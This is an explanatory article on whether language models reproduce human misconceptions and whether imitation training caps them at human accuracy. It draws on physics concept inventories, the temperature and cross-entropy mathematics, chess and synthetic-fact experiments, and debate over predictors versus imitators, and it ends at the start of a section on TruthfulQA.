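# Do language models inherit common human misconceptions?

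## Misconceptions, answer distributions and how language models are trained

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict text, most of it written by people. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini run on language models. What people write contains mistakes, and some recur so reliably that researchers in education and psychology have catalogued them. Examples include mistakes about why things keep moving, what a run of coin flips implies for the next flip, and how to borrow in subtraction. A program that learns by imitation might pick these up too, perhaps even in the proportions in which people make them. That would help teachers who want a model to stand in for a class of students, but it would disappoint anyone who hopes that a model can be right where most people are wrong. The pessimistic hypothesis, called the imitation ceiling, is that training on human text limits a model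 to the accuracy of the people it imitates, or to their most common answer.

### A ball thrown upward

Suppose that 100 students in a first physics course answer this question: ignoring air resistance, which forces act on a ball thrown straight up after it leaves the hand? The invented numbers below show how their answers divide.

| Answer | Share of students (invented) |
|---|---|
| Gravity only (correct) | 30% |
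| Gravity, and an upward force that fades as the ball rises | 45% |
| Gravity, and a constant upward force that stops at the top | 15% |
| No force until the top, then gravity | 10% |

The four shares together are the class's answer distribution. Gravity alone is correct because the hand stops pushing when contact ends. The ball keeps rising because it already has speed, and gravity gradually slows it. A student who picks the fading force probably thinks that motion needs something to sustain it, so the throw must have given the ball a push that gradually runs out. Physicists call this supposed push impetus. Wells, Henderson and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Structure of Misconceptions in the Force Concept Inventory*, describe the same idea in students who expect a ball to keep curving after it leaves a circular track.

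That carry-over makes it a misconception, meaning a wrong rule or belief that a person applies consistently, so that it produces predictable wrong answers. A slip is a one-off error that follows no rule. A student who knows that only gravity acts may tick the wrong box, but will probably tick the right one tomorrow. Guesses spread out across the options. If the 70 students who missed the question had picked blindly among the three wrong answers, each answer would have drawn about 23 of them, far fewer than the 45 who chose the most popular one.

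Still, a single question cannot show which of the 45 students believe in impetus and which slipped or guessed. To find out, one has to ask the same students several questions. Wells and colleagues looked for wrong answers that students tended to give together, using responses from roughly 4,500 students before a mechanics course and 4,700 after it. They found nine groups of such answers before the course and eleven after. Most of the groups matched known misconceptions, and the rest arose because some questions share a set-up. Brown and VanLehn worked from a similar catalogue of systematic subtraction errors, which their group had drawn from thousands of students' work.

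Students are not fully consistent, though. *Repair Theory*, a summary of VanLehn's research, distinguishes systematic errors from slips but adds that pupils switch from one wrong procedure to another. *Model Analysis*, a work on measuring what physics students believe, describes classes in which most individuals mix correct and incorrect ideas from question to question. A rival account, "knowledge in pieces", holds that students have many small intuitions and that the wording of a question activates only some of them. Wells and colleagues say their statistics cannot decide between the accounts.

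A concept inventory is a multiple-choice test whose wrong options, or distractors, come from errors that researchers have already documented. In the best-known one, the Force Concept Inventory, they come from the answers that students gave most often in interviews, according to *Interpreting gains and losses in conceptual test using Item Response Theory* (2015). This makes wrong answers informative, but students can choose only errors the designers thought to include.

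The thrown ball is one of the inventory's questions. Maries and Singh (2013) published the actual share of students who chose each answer in traditionally taught courses at the University of Pittsburgh, in *Exploring Pedagogical Content Knowledge of Physics Instructors and Teaching Assistants*.

| Group | Gravity only | Fading upward force on the way up |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra-based course, before teaching | 12% | 64% |
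| Algebra-based course, after teaching | 35% | 50% |
| Calculus-based course, before teaching | 33% | 51% |
| Calculus-based course, after teaching | 61% | 31% |

The distribution of human answers to this question therefore depends on which group is asked and at what point in their education. A study that compares a model with "students" uses only one of these distributions.

### Where a model's distribution comes from

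A language model handles text in tokens, pieces about the size of a short word. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. During training, the procedure checks how much probability the model gave to the token that actually followed in a passage, then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token a little more probable. This is repeated over trillions of tokens, without checking whether the passages are true. The model's probabilities therefore move towards how often each token follows the preceding context in the training text. The openings of a textbook chapter and a confused forum post call for different continuations, even when both are about the same subject. This process is imitation training, and a model trained only in this way is a base model.

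To generate an answer, software draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. Asking the same question 100 times and counting how often each answer appears gives the model's own answer distribution.

A setting called temperature changes the draw. At temperature *T* the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

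*p*ᵢ(*T*) = *p*ᵢ^(1/*T*) / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ^(1/*T*)

An imaginary base model has learned the invented class's answers exactly and replies with a single letter. At temperature 1 it gives the four answers as often as the class did, at 30, 45, 15 and 10%. At 0.5 the formula squares the probabilities, and the shares become about 28, 62, 7 and 3%. Near 0 the model gives the fading-force answer practically every time and almost never gives the correct one, although it still assigns the correct answer a probability of 30%. Temperatures above 1 flatten the shares, but no temperature changes their order.

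The formula is exact only for one-token replies. If a model writes out its reasoning first, it samples hundreds of tokens before it reaches an answer, and the only practical way to estimate its answer distribution is to run it repeatedly and count the answers. In *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026) ran each question 30 times per model at temperature 0.7. They had to turn off GPT-5.2's reasoning mode because OpenAI's interface does not accept a temperature setting with reasoning on.

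Developers turn base models into the chatbots people use by training them further on instructions, human ratings of their replies and problems with checkable answers. This post-training changes the probability of an answer for reasons unrelated to how often people write it. If a chatbot answers the thrown ball question correctly, that may be due to the text it first learned to imitate or to post-training. Telling which requires comparing a base model with its own post-trained version.

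### Four claims about inheritance

"Models inherit human misconceptions" can mean several things. In roughly rising order of strength:

1. Same difficulty: the questions that many students miss are the ones the model often misses.
2. Same top error: the model's most frequent wrong answer is the students' modal distractor, the wrong option that most students choose.
3. Same proportions: the model's wrong answers divide among the options as the students' do.
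4. Same rule: one wrong belief or procedure produces the answers in both.

To test whether the same questions are hard for students and the model, researchers can take a long list of questions and compare the fraction of students who got each one right with the fraction of the model's samples that did. The claim holds if the two fractions rise and fall together. But scoring answers only as right or wrong doesn't record which wrong answer was given. A model that was right about the ball in 30% of samples, and otherwise always answered that no force acts until the top, would match the invented class perfectly on difficulty but share almost none of its misconceptions.

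In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) had ten openly available models role-play pupils of varying ability on 631 mathematics questions from the US national school assessment. The best combination of models tracked real success rates well, with a correlation of 0.82 for the oldest pupils. But the role-played pupils' most common wrong answer matched the real pupils' on only about 31 to 47% of questions. Acquaye and colleagues set chance at 20 to 25%, which looks too low. Picking at random from only the wrong options would produce a match a quarter of the time with four wrong options and a third of the time with three, so the weakest of these results may be no better than chance. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) reports that questions that are hard for people are often trivial for models, even when the prompt asks for a weak student's answers.

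To test for the same top error, one takes the questions that the model misses and counts how often it chose the students' most common wrong answer. With three distractors, the baseline is again a third. A high score does not show that the model's errors occur in the same proportions as the students'. A model that said "fading force" every time it erred would score 100%, even though 25 of the invented class's 70 wrong answers were something else. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, measured both kinds of match on 3,202 questions. When their models answered wrongly, they chose the students' most common wrong answer 49 to 59% of the time, clearly above chance. The correlation between the probabilities the models gave to the wrong options and the shares of students who chose them was only 0.28 to 0.37. The two figures do not cover quite the same questions,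 since the first leaves out those the model got right, but the drop is in the direction one would expect.

Whether two sets of answers have "the same proportions" can depend on whether the correct answer is included. In the Pittsburgh classes, the share of correct answers rose from 12% in the weakest group to 61% in the strongest, but the fading force made up roughly three quarters of the wrong answers throughout. Teaching led more people to the correct answer without much changing the mix of errors among the rest. Similarly, a model that is right 90% of the time could still have inherited the invented class's mix of errors. Out of 1,000 samples, 100 would be wrong, split about 64, 21 and 14 (these sum to 99 because of rounding). With only 30 samples per question, such a model would make about three errors, too few to show the mix. Tufino and colleagues therefore treat their question-by-question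 comparisons as descriptive.

Matching proportions can still have unrelated causes. On one question in the test that Tufino and colleagues used, Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose one wrong option in 23% of runs, and the same option was the students' most common error, at 12%. When the researchers read the model's written steps, they found that every one of its errors on that question began with a wrong description of the picture, followed by sound physics. Answer counts alone could not have distinguished this from a misconception about physics.

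Showing that a model follows the same rule as students therefore requires new questions on which that rule predicts a different answer from its rivals. The impetus rule predicts an upward force on a ball thrown upward, but none on a ball dropped from a window. A system that had only learned to associate questions about balls with upward forces might give the same wrong answer to both. It is fair to compare models with real students, who also mix their ideas, rather than with an imaginary student who always applies the impetus rule.

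### Whose distribution?

In the invented class, 45% means that 45 people gave the answer, whereas a model's 45% means that one system gave it in 45 draws out of 100. A student who believes in impetus tends to show it again on the next question, and Wells and colleagues used this pattern to find misconceptions. Separate runs of a model carry nothing over, so a fading force in the answer to question one doesn't make an impetus answer to question two more likely. Independent samples can therefore match a class's totals on every question without reproducing the consistency of individual students' answers.

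An individual person's answers can also vary. *Interpreting gains and losses in conceptual test using Item Response Theory* cites a study in which students took the Force Concept Inventory twice and changed 31% of their answers, although their total scores stayed highly reliable. Some of the variation in any class's answers therefore comes from individual students answering inconsistently, and repeatedly sampling a language model resembles this part of the variation.

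Raising the temperature does not supply the missing variety in answers. Brousse and Radpour (2026), in *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, asked 108 people and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to rate someone's ability from sentences containing "even" or "only". They sampled the model 20 times per prompt at temperature 1. On the "only" sentences, people averaged 4.31 out of 5, while the model answered 5 every time. Changing the temperature between 0 and 2 made little difference on a subset of the sentences, because temperature has little effect when almost all the probability is on one answer. This is one post-trained model on one language task, and a base model might well behave differently. Pooling many models does not obviously help either. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) tested 34 models on a word-listing task, individually and in combination,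 and none of the combinations reproduced the full variety between people. Models from different companies used largely the same words.

A second mismatch, on the human side, is that the people who write about mechanics online are mostly not the students who take the tests. A student who believes in the fading force typically expresses that belief by marking an answer sheet. Textbooks, lecture notes and worked solutions come from people who passed the course, and when they mention the fading force, it is often to warn readers that the idea is wrong.

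Experts' ideas about students' errors are also inaccurate. Maries and Singh asked 30 physics instructors and 25 first-year graduate students to name the most common wrong answer to each question. For the question about a thrown ball, 47% of the instructors and 16% of the graduate students identified it. For a chair standing on a floor, nearly half of each group expected students to say that no forces act, but only 1% of students did. The graduate students also had misconceptions of their own, and 24% of them gave the standard wrong answer about a car pushing a truck. This evidence is indirect because it comes from questionnaires rather than web pages. But it suggests that human text about mechanics contains a different mix of errors from the one any classroom would produce, and that a model that imitated the text perfectly would inherit the text's mix.

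Chatbots' results are consistent with this but don't prove it. *AI and the FCI* (2023) reports that ChatGPT answered the thrown-ball question correctly, while 38% of one class had chosen an option with an upward force even after instruction. ChatGPT was then an early system, and the test had long been available online. More recently, Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97% on the unpublished mechanics test that Tufino and colleagues used, and the students averaged 62%. Both systems had been post-trained, so neither result shows how much of the accuracy came from the pretraining text.

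## What a perfect imitator would answer

A theoretical model that imitates perfectly is easier to analyze than a post-trained chatbot. It has unlimited text to learn from and enough flexibility to learn any pattern in that text. Simple algebra shows how it would answer the question about the thrown ball, and under what conditions it could do better than the people it copied.

### Why an exact copy has the lowest loss

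For each token in the training text, the model's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that token. A model that gave the token 50% loses about 0.69, and one that gave it 1% loses 4.61. Researchers call the average penalty the cross-entropy, and training pushes it down. Suppose that a share *q*ᵢ of writers give answer *i* to some question, and that the model gives that answer the probability *p*ᵢ. The cross-entropy on the question is then

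*H*(*q*, *p*) = −Σᵢ *q*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

In the invented class, 30% of students answered correctly that only gravity acts on the ball, 45% added a fading upward force, and 15% and 10% made the other two errors. A model that copies those four shares has a cross-entropy of 1.24. A model that puts 97% on the correct answer and 1% on each error has a cross-entropy of 3.23, because 70% of students gave answers to which it assigned only 1%. Putting 97% on the fading force and 1% on each other answer also does worse than copying the shares, at 2.55.

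No other set of probabilities beats the exact copy. To see why, split the cross-entropy in two:

−Σᵢ *q*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ = −Σᵢ *q*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ + Σᵢ *q*ᵢ log(*q*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ)

The first term on the right depends only on the writers, so no model can change it. The second is never negative. Since log *t* is at most *t* − 1, Σ *q*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ) is at most Σ (*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ), which is zero because the *p*ᵢ and the *q*ᵢ each add up to one. The second term, Σ *q*ᵢ log(*q*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ), is the negative of that first sum, so it is at least zero. It equals zero only when the model's probabilities match the writers' shares, so the ideal model gives each answer, including the wrong ones, as often as the writers do.

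### The average of the sources

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, work out what follows when the text has many authors. They call the authors experts, however weak they are. Let there be *k* of them, and let *f*ᵢ(*y*|*x*) be the probability that source *i* gives answer *y* to question *x*. If all of them contribute equally, the answers in the text follow the mixture

*m*(*y*|*x*) = (1/*k*) Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*y*|*x*)

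and by the argument above, so do the ideal model's. Now give every answer a score, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and write *R* for the average score on a test. Expected scores are linear in the probabilities, meaning that mixing two distributions half and half gives a score halfway between theirs. Hence

*R*(*m*) = (1/*k*) Σᵢ *R*(*f*ᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ *R*(*f*ᵢ)

An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so the model cannot score higher than its best source. This is the simplest form of the imitation ceiling, and the model can fall well below it. For example, a model that imitates two students equally often, one who gets 80% and another who gets 40%, will get 60%.

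The proof holds only at temperature 1, where the model samples from exactly the distribution it has learned. It also assumes that every source answers every question equally often, and that every question on the test could have come up in training. Neither assumption holds for real text, because people write about some subjects far more than others, and users ask things that nobody has written about. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that uneven contributions might let a model exceed the ceiling, but they concentrate on temperature and leave that analysis to later work.

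### Lowering the temperature

Lowering the temperature makes the most common answer more likely. On the thrown-ball question, that answer is wrong. On a second invented question, 40% of people are right and the other 60% split evenly among three wrong answers, so the most common answer is correct. The table shows how often the perfect imitator would be right on each question.

| Temperature | Thrown ball (shares of 30, 45, 15 and 10%) | Scattered errors (shares of 40, 20, 20 and 20%) |
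|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 57% |
| 0.25 | 16% | 84% |
| 0.1 | 2% | over 99% |
| Near 0 | 0% | 100% |

The people behind the two columns have similar ability, but their errors are distributed differently. Independent errors are spread over many wrong answers, so none of those answers becomes the most common. When people share an error, they give the same wrong answer, which may then become more common than the correct one. Low temperature removes independent errors and entrenches shared ones, which by definition include misconceptions.

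At a temperature near zero, a perfect imitator gives the answer with the most support among its sources, even if that answer lacks a majority. Its answer can therefore depend heavily on who the sources are, as the four Pittsburgh groups described earlier show. More students chose gravity alone than the fading force only in the group tested after the calculus-based course. A perfect imitator of that group would always answer correctly at this temperature, while an imitator of any of the other three never would.

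At near-zero temperature, a perfect imitator's score on a whole test is the fraction of questions on which the most popular answer is correct. This can be much higher than the class average. In a class that averages 55%, the correct answer might well be the most popular one on 80% of the questions, and an imitator of that class would score 80%. It would also miss the same 20% every time, and those would tend to be the questions on which people share a misconception.

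Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that sampling at any low enough temperature beats the best source if and only if always taking the most probable answer does. (Their temperature formula exponentiates the probabilities, so it differs from the standard one at intermediate settings, but the two agree in the limit.) They describe two situations in which voting is certain to help. In one, a single source knows every answer but sometimes picks at random. A person who did that 60% of the time on four-option questions would be right 55% of the time and choose each wrong option 15% of the time. As long as the source doesn't always pick at random, the correct answer remains the most probable, so the imitator becomes perfect at low temperature.

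In the other situation, each source knows one subject and guesses about the rest. If ten such people answer a four-option question and only one knows the subject, that person contributes a tenth of the answers, all correct, and the other nine people's guesses spread evenly across the options. The correct option gets 32.5% of the answers and each wrong option gets 22.5%, so one informed person in ten is enough to make the correct answer the most common.

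That result depends on the other nine guessing at random. If two of them share a misconception and the other seven guess, the correct option gets 27.5% of the answers and the misconception gets 37.5%. Physics students don't guess about the thrown ball, so a lone expert among them would be outvoted.

At low temperature, a model picks the most probable next step, which does not always lead to the most common conclusion when an answer is longer than one token. Suppose 60% of writers begin their explanation of the thrown ball with gravity and 40% with the throw. Of those who begin with gravity, 55% add that nothing else acts, and the rest add a fading push. Everyone who begins with the throw also ends up describing a fading push, so 67% of all the explanations are wrong. But a model that takes the most probable step each time begins with gravity, adds that nothing else acts, and gets the question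 right. With other numbers, it could give the misconception even though most writers were right. Finding the most common conclusion requires sampling many complete answers and counting how many reach each one.

Long outputs can also get stuck in loops. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) describes a small model trained on walks that repeatedly return to the same starting point and take each of several branches equally often. The trained model gave slightly higher probability to one or two branches, and to the same ones on every return, so at low temperature it kept repeating the same path. The small error became a large one because it was consistent, much as a misconception does in a vote.

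### Chess players rated below 1000

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on chess, where skill is easy to measure. They took about a billion games that people played on the website Lichess between January and October 2023, and made datasets that each left out players rated above 1000, 1300 or 1500. On each dataset they trained a model to predict the written record of a game one character at a time. The models had 50 million parameters, far fewer than a typical chatbot, and were given no board, rules or player ratings. To rate the models, the researchers had each play 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, set to three of its weaker levels. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

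At temperature 1, no model exceeded its cap, as the theory predicts. At temperature 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, which put the first about 500 points above the strongest player it had imitated. The model capped at 1500 did not exceed 1500.

Weak players often play sensibly for many moves and then blunder. If players blunder in different ways, averaging over thousands of them gives the sound move the highest probability, and a low temperature selects it. To check this, the researchers took 100 games by the model capped at 1000 and compared the move it had chosen in each position at temperature 0.001 with 100 alternatives sampled at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of only 2.15 percentage points, from 37.8% to just under 40%. Most of the improvement came from a few positions where the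 gain was much larger, as expected if low temperature helps by avoiding blunders. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 23% to 30%. The other 70% include mistakes the players have in common and mistakes due to what the small model failed to learn.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the highest cap yielded nothing because stronger players' errors are less random, which leaves less for voting to remove. In their account, a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 with noise added, but a player rated 1500 does not resemble a noisy 2000. Programmable Mutter's *When AIs outperform the experts that train them, is that AGI?* gives the same explanation and describes much of the variety among middling players as noise. In support of the idea, Zhang and colleagues found that players' moves in roughly 3,000 common positions became less varied as the cap rose. But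 most positions after the sixteenth move occur only once in the data, so the measurement leaves out much of the middle of the game, where many blunders presumably happen.

Two models with caps 300 points apart ended up equally strong, but this could also be because a small network playing without a board can't get much beyond 1500, whatever its data. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is correct, but it establishes that a model can beat all of its sources by imitation alone, and the direction of the temperature effect is hard to explain any other way.

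Zhang and colleagues also tested ordinary language, giving models of 163 million to 7 billion parameters questions about Wikipedia passages. Lower temperatures improved the answers here too. The passages contain the answers, so misconceptions have little chance to affect the results. The researchers present low temperature as a way to remove errors and say they have no evidence of new abstract reasoning.

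### Who writes about what

A year later, some of the same researchers distinguished three ways an imitator could outdo its sources: denoising, selection and generalisation (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*). Denoising is the vote described above. Selection means giving the answer of whoever knows the subject, and generalisation means working out something that no single source knew.

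For their experiments, the researchers took a real network of facts, replaced the people and places with fictional ones, and created simulated authors who each knew some of the facts. These authors wrote paragraphs of sentences such as "The capital of Dorvania is Melk" (an invented example of the format), and the researchers trained a small language model on the paragraphs. Because the facts were fictional, the model could not have learned them anywhere else.

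In the denoising experiment, every author got only 20% of the facts right. With 100 authors, the model completed over 80% of the facts correctly at temperature 0, but at temperature 1 it stayed close to the authors' accuracy. The way the errors were made helps explain the gap. A program replaced true facts with false ones separately for each author, swapping in another name of the same kind. On a typical fact, about 20 authors gave the true name and the other 80 gave many different wrong ones, so the authors made many errors but shared no misconceptions.

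In discussing selection, Abreu and colleagues concede that "nonexperts often share their misconceptions about a topic, so their errors are rarely uncorrelated." Voting is unreliable in that case, so they propose dropping the assumption that every source answers every question equally often. A lawyer comments on law more than a physicist does, so text about law reflects the lawyer's knowledge more than the physicist's.

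Suppose two writers are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% of the time in the other's, and a test covers both fields equally. Each writer scores 60%. If each wrote half the text in each field, a perfect imitator sampled at temperature 1 would also score 60%. If each instead wrote 80% of the text in their own field, the imitator would score 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%, which is higher than either writer's score, without any voting.

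For two sources *a* and *b*, Abreu and colleagues prove that beating both at temperature 1 requires

E[(*r*ₐ − *r*_b)(*g*ₐ − *g*_b)] > 0

Here *r* is a source's expected score on a question, *g* is its share of the text about that question, and E is the average over the test. For the model to beat both sources, the source that scores higher on a question must tend to write more of the text about it. The model's score on a question is *g*ₐ*r*ₐ + *g*_b*r*_b, and the two shares add to one. Beating *a* therefore requires E[*g*_b(*r*_b − *r*ₐ)] > 0, and beating *b* requires E[*g*ₐ(*r*ₐ − *r*_b)] > 0. Adding the two inequalities gives the condition.

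However, meeting the condition does not guarantee success. If the physicist were better than the lawyer at everything, including law, no mixture of the two could outperform the physicist, even if the physicist wrote most on the subjects where the gap between them was widest.

Selection can also make an imitator do worse than the average person. Cunningham (2023), who made a similar argument two years earlier in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, warns that this will happen if the people who write most about a subject know least about it. Cunningham's examples are conspiracy theories, partisan politics and pseudoscience. In the case of the lawyer and the physicist, the model's score would fall to 42% if each wrote only 20% of the text in their own field.

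Selection probably helps in mechanics, because people who passed the course write the textbooks. Suppose that experts always give the correct answer about the ball and that everyone else answers like the invented class. The correct answer becomes more common than the fading force once experts write about 13% of the relevant text. If everyone else answers like the weakest Pittsburgh group, in which 12% were right and 64% chose the fading force, experts need to write about 34%. Above such a threshold, low temperature makes correct answers more likely instead of less. For well-documented physics, the experts' real share could easily be above either figure, though nobody in these studies has measured it. It is likely to be lower for beliefs that experts seldom write about.

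A chatbot user can also change how often a perfect imitator gives each answer by rewording the question. If the question is written in the style of a textbook, the imitator will mostly answer as textbook writers would, because they write most of the text in that style.

In their selection experiment, Abreu and colleagues divided the invented facts into 5,000 areas and varied how strictly authors kept to the areas they knew. With enough authors, accuracy came close to 100% even when each knew only 1% of the facts, and it rose the more strictly they kept to their own areas. But the false facts were again random replacements, so the experiment demonstrates selection among people who are ignorant in different ways. It doesn't demonstrate selection among people who share a misconception, which is the case that motivated it. Training on deliberately consistent errors is a harder test.

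By generalising, a model can give answers that neither a vote among authors nor the choice of one author could produce. For example, one author might know which city a person was born in, and another might know who governs that city, while nobody knows who governs the person's birthplace. Abreu and colleagues trained a model on single facts and on 80,000 such combinations, each of which one author could have made alone, then tested it on combinations that linked one author's area to another's. The model got 34% right, compared with 20% for guessing from how often names occur together. Rephrasing the single facts in various ways raised the model's score to 37%.

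Letting the model write down the intermediate step, in this example the city, raised accuracy to over 60%. Once the model has written the city, it needs only a fact that some author knew, so a chain of thought turns generalisation into two rounds of selection. Combining facts does not by itself protect against misconceptions, because if most authors have the first fact wrong, the combined answer will be wrong too.

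Cunningham sorts the possible outcomes by how impressive they are. A model might make smaller errors than the average person, or than the average of everybody's answers, or it might beat the best single person. Reducing noise and combining expertise can achieve all of these. It is much harder to beat, on every question, the person who is best at that question. Cunningham argues that this requires a model to fill gaps between what different people know, find patterns that people miss, or use knowledge that people have but cannot put into words. The distinction hardly matters for the thrown ball, because plenty of people know the answer and the imitator only has to give it.

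### Predicting people and being one

So far the sources have been people who state what they believe. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) objects that predicting text can take more ability than writing it. (GPTs are OpenAI's language models, but he uses the name for the whole type.) One of his examples is a list in which each line gives a large number and then the two primes that multiply to make it. Anyone can write such a line by choosing two primes and multiplying them, but predicting it from left to right requires factoring the number. The results section of a scientific paper is also hard to predict, because the researchers had to run an experiment to find out what to write. He also notes that people spend hours on passages that a model must predict in a fixed number of steps per token.

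Yudkowsky argues that a model learns to predict human errors, and that someone can predict exactly which mistakes you will make without being prone to them. He compares such a predictor to an actress playing you. She will make your mistakes on stage, but you can't tell from them how she would think for herself.

Yudkowsky concludes that the training task is harder than being a human, so human ability cannot be the upper limit. Others have made the same argument with different examples. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, which is older than Yudkowsky's essay, imagines that the internet contains many games between chess programs. Even if people typed in the moves, predicting them well takes chess skill at the programs' level. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*,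 uses the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who recorded the position of Mars night after night without knowing the law behind it. To keep getting better at predicting his notebook, a model would need to capture regularities that he never found. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, published by AGI Friday in the summer of 2026, uses doctors who record the symptoms of a disease they do not understand.

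None of this contradicts the proof about averages. In all these examples, the next word is determined by something other than a person's opinion, such as a planet, a disease or a chess program. The proof still limits the imitator to the level of its best source, but the sources now include nature, and what nature actually does is correct by definition, so the limit is not a concern.

But a question about the forces on a ball usually calls for someone's opinion. Cunningham compares a prompt that asks where Venus will be on 16 June with one that asks the model to complete the sentence "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be". If the model had found a regularity unknown to astronomers, we should expect it to answer the question as an astronomer would and use the regularity only to complete the observation. Similarly, a model might complete a table of a ball's measured heights perfectly, which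 takes correct physics, but appeal to a fading force when asked to explain the motion as a student would. Yudkowsky's actress also gives the wrong answer when her part calls for it, even though she knows better. Yudkowsky's argument is about what a model can learn, while the averaging argument is about what it will output.

The replies to Yudkowsky in April 2023 accepted that human ability is no ceiling in principle, but disputed how much follows from that. The objection most relevant to misconceptions came from Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, in the discussion below Yudkowsky's essay. Kulveit argued that every real model has limited computing power and has to use it where it improves its predictions. Random errors are impossible to predict in detail, so a model will not use its capacity on them. But the simplest way to predict systematic errors is often to emulate the process that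 produces them. For example, a student's belief in impetus is a compact rule that predicts many answers. A model with limited capacity might well learn the rule itself, rather than become the detached observer of believers that Yudkowsky imagines.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop training on human feedback, agreed there that GPTs are predictors but asked where their useful thinking happens. A model could forecast a news event directly, or it could predict what a person would write when reasoning about the event step by step. To the extent that the written reasoning gives better forecasts, the model's ability comes from having copied human steps of thought. Christiano granted that a near-perfect predictor would have almost no use for copied steps, but he expected AI to be transformative well before it came near that limit, so the question has to be settled by experiment. A model that copies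 human reasoning can also copy its errors. If it learned to reason about balls from students' explanations, it would reach the students' conclusions.

He also doubted that difficulty in principle is informative. If each player in a game of rock, paper, scissors saw the opponent's move beforehand in unbreakable encryption, perfect play would require breaking the code, which would make the game extraordinarily hard. But a player who won a third of the time would still have shown no ability.

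A commenter called titotal argued that a predictor trained only on human chess games would put its effort into modelling the psychology of the best human players, and would lose badly to a program built to win. The experiment by Zhang and colleagues a year later partly supports this. Their models' ratings were hundreds of points above those of the players they had learned from, but only about level with Stockfish's weakest setting. Tom Shlomi replied to titotal that the order of a text matters. If a record gives the result before the moves, one can begin it with "White wins" and let the model fill in moves that lead there. Zhang and colleagues mention earlier work in which models prompted with a high score did better than any example they had seen. This can't be done with exam questions unless the text somehow marks correct answers in advance.

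A reader of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* raised another objection, from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, about long outputs. A model learns from text that people wrote, but when it generates an answer it has to build on its own words. If it falsely states that the queen has been captured in a chess game, that statement becomes part of the context, and the model continues as if it were true. Newer models have handled long outputs better than this objection predicted. AGI Friday rates a week with Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model that writes software over long stretches, above a week with a full-time junior developer. But such models rely heavily on post-training, so their success does not show that pure imitation would have avoided the problem. In 2024 a reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* had already called the question of pure imitation academic, because developers were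 adding synthetic data and human feedback.

Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* objects to calling a language model a "predictor." Evolution selected people for reproduction, yet someone doing a sum is not thinking about reproduction. Similarly, training on prediction shapes a model without determining what goes on inside it. When Anthropic researchers studied how the company's model Claude decides where to break a line of text, they found it comparing positions along curves in a six-dimensional space, which nobody could have guessed from the training objective. By the same reasoning, low prediction error on students' answers would not show whether a model had absorbed the impetus rule or had only learned when students apply it.

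The closest thing to a direct test uses planetary orbits, much like the example of Brahe's notebook. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a model on simulated orbits until it could accurately predict the paths of planets, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it on a small set of examples to report the force on a planet at each point. This should have been easy if the model had learned Newton's mechanics while learning to predict. But the forces it reported were inaccurate, and the law of gravity that best described them was nonsensical and changed with the set of solar systems tested. The model had apparently learned a collection of local tricks that were good enough for predicting positions but useless for anything else. *If Anyone Builds It* cites such results as a sign that the models of early 2025 could not yet surpass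 their teachers. It adds that AI has since begun to do novel mathematical work and to outperform human mathematicians in some ways.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to the design of the model. The earlier study had split each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, and the model never fully learned which tokens were neighbours in space. In its internal map, a circular orbit appeared as a fuzzy cloud. With continuous coordinates, and noise added during training to stop small errors from accumulating, the model fitted ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had done. To get it to compute Newton's forces, the researchers also had to restrict it to the last few positions. When it was given a longer history, it continued the curve instead.

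A model can predict the same orbit by continuing the curve or by computing the force, so accurate prediction did not determine which method training would produce. Like the model that failed to find Newton's law, language models use long histories and work with separate tokens. Prose about motion might push them towards similar shortcuts, though this is a guess, and a perfect score at predicting what people write about a thrown ball would not rule that out.

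## Which human errors survive training

A model that imitated its training text perfectly would repeat each falsehood as often as people wrote it. Real models learn imperfectly, and some errors may be harder to learn than others, so it takes experiments to find out which ones survive. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is the best-known early attempt. It contains 817 questions that some people would answer falsely, in 38 categories that include health, law and conspiracy theories.

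### Larger models that did worse

Lin and colleagues distinguish two causes of false answers. One is that the model hasn't learned a task well enough. When asked for 1,241 × 123, for example, OpenAI's GPT-3 gave 14,812 instead of 152,643. Hardly anyone can have written that wrong answer before, and better training should help. The other cause is the training text itself. GPT-3's answer that cracking your knuckles a lot may give you arthritis repeats something people do write. Lin and colleagues call a false answer an imitative falsehood if it has a high probability in the text the model learned from. Better imitation makes such answers more likely, so they expected larger models to do worse on questions of this kind, a pattern they call inverse scaling.

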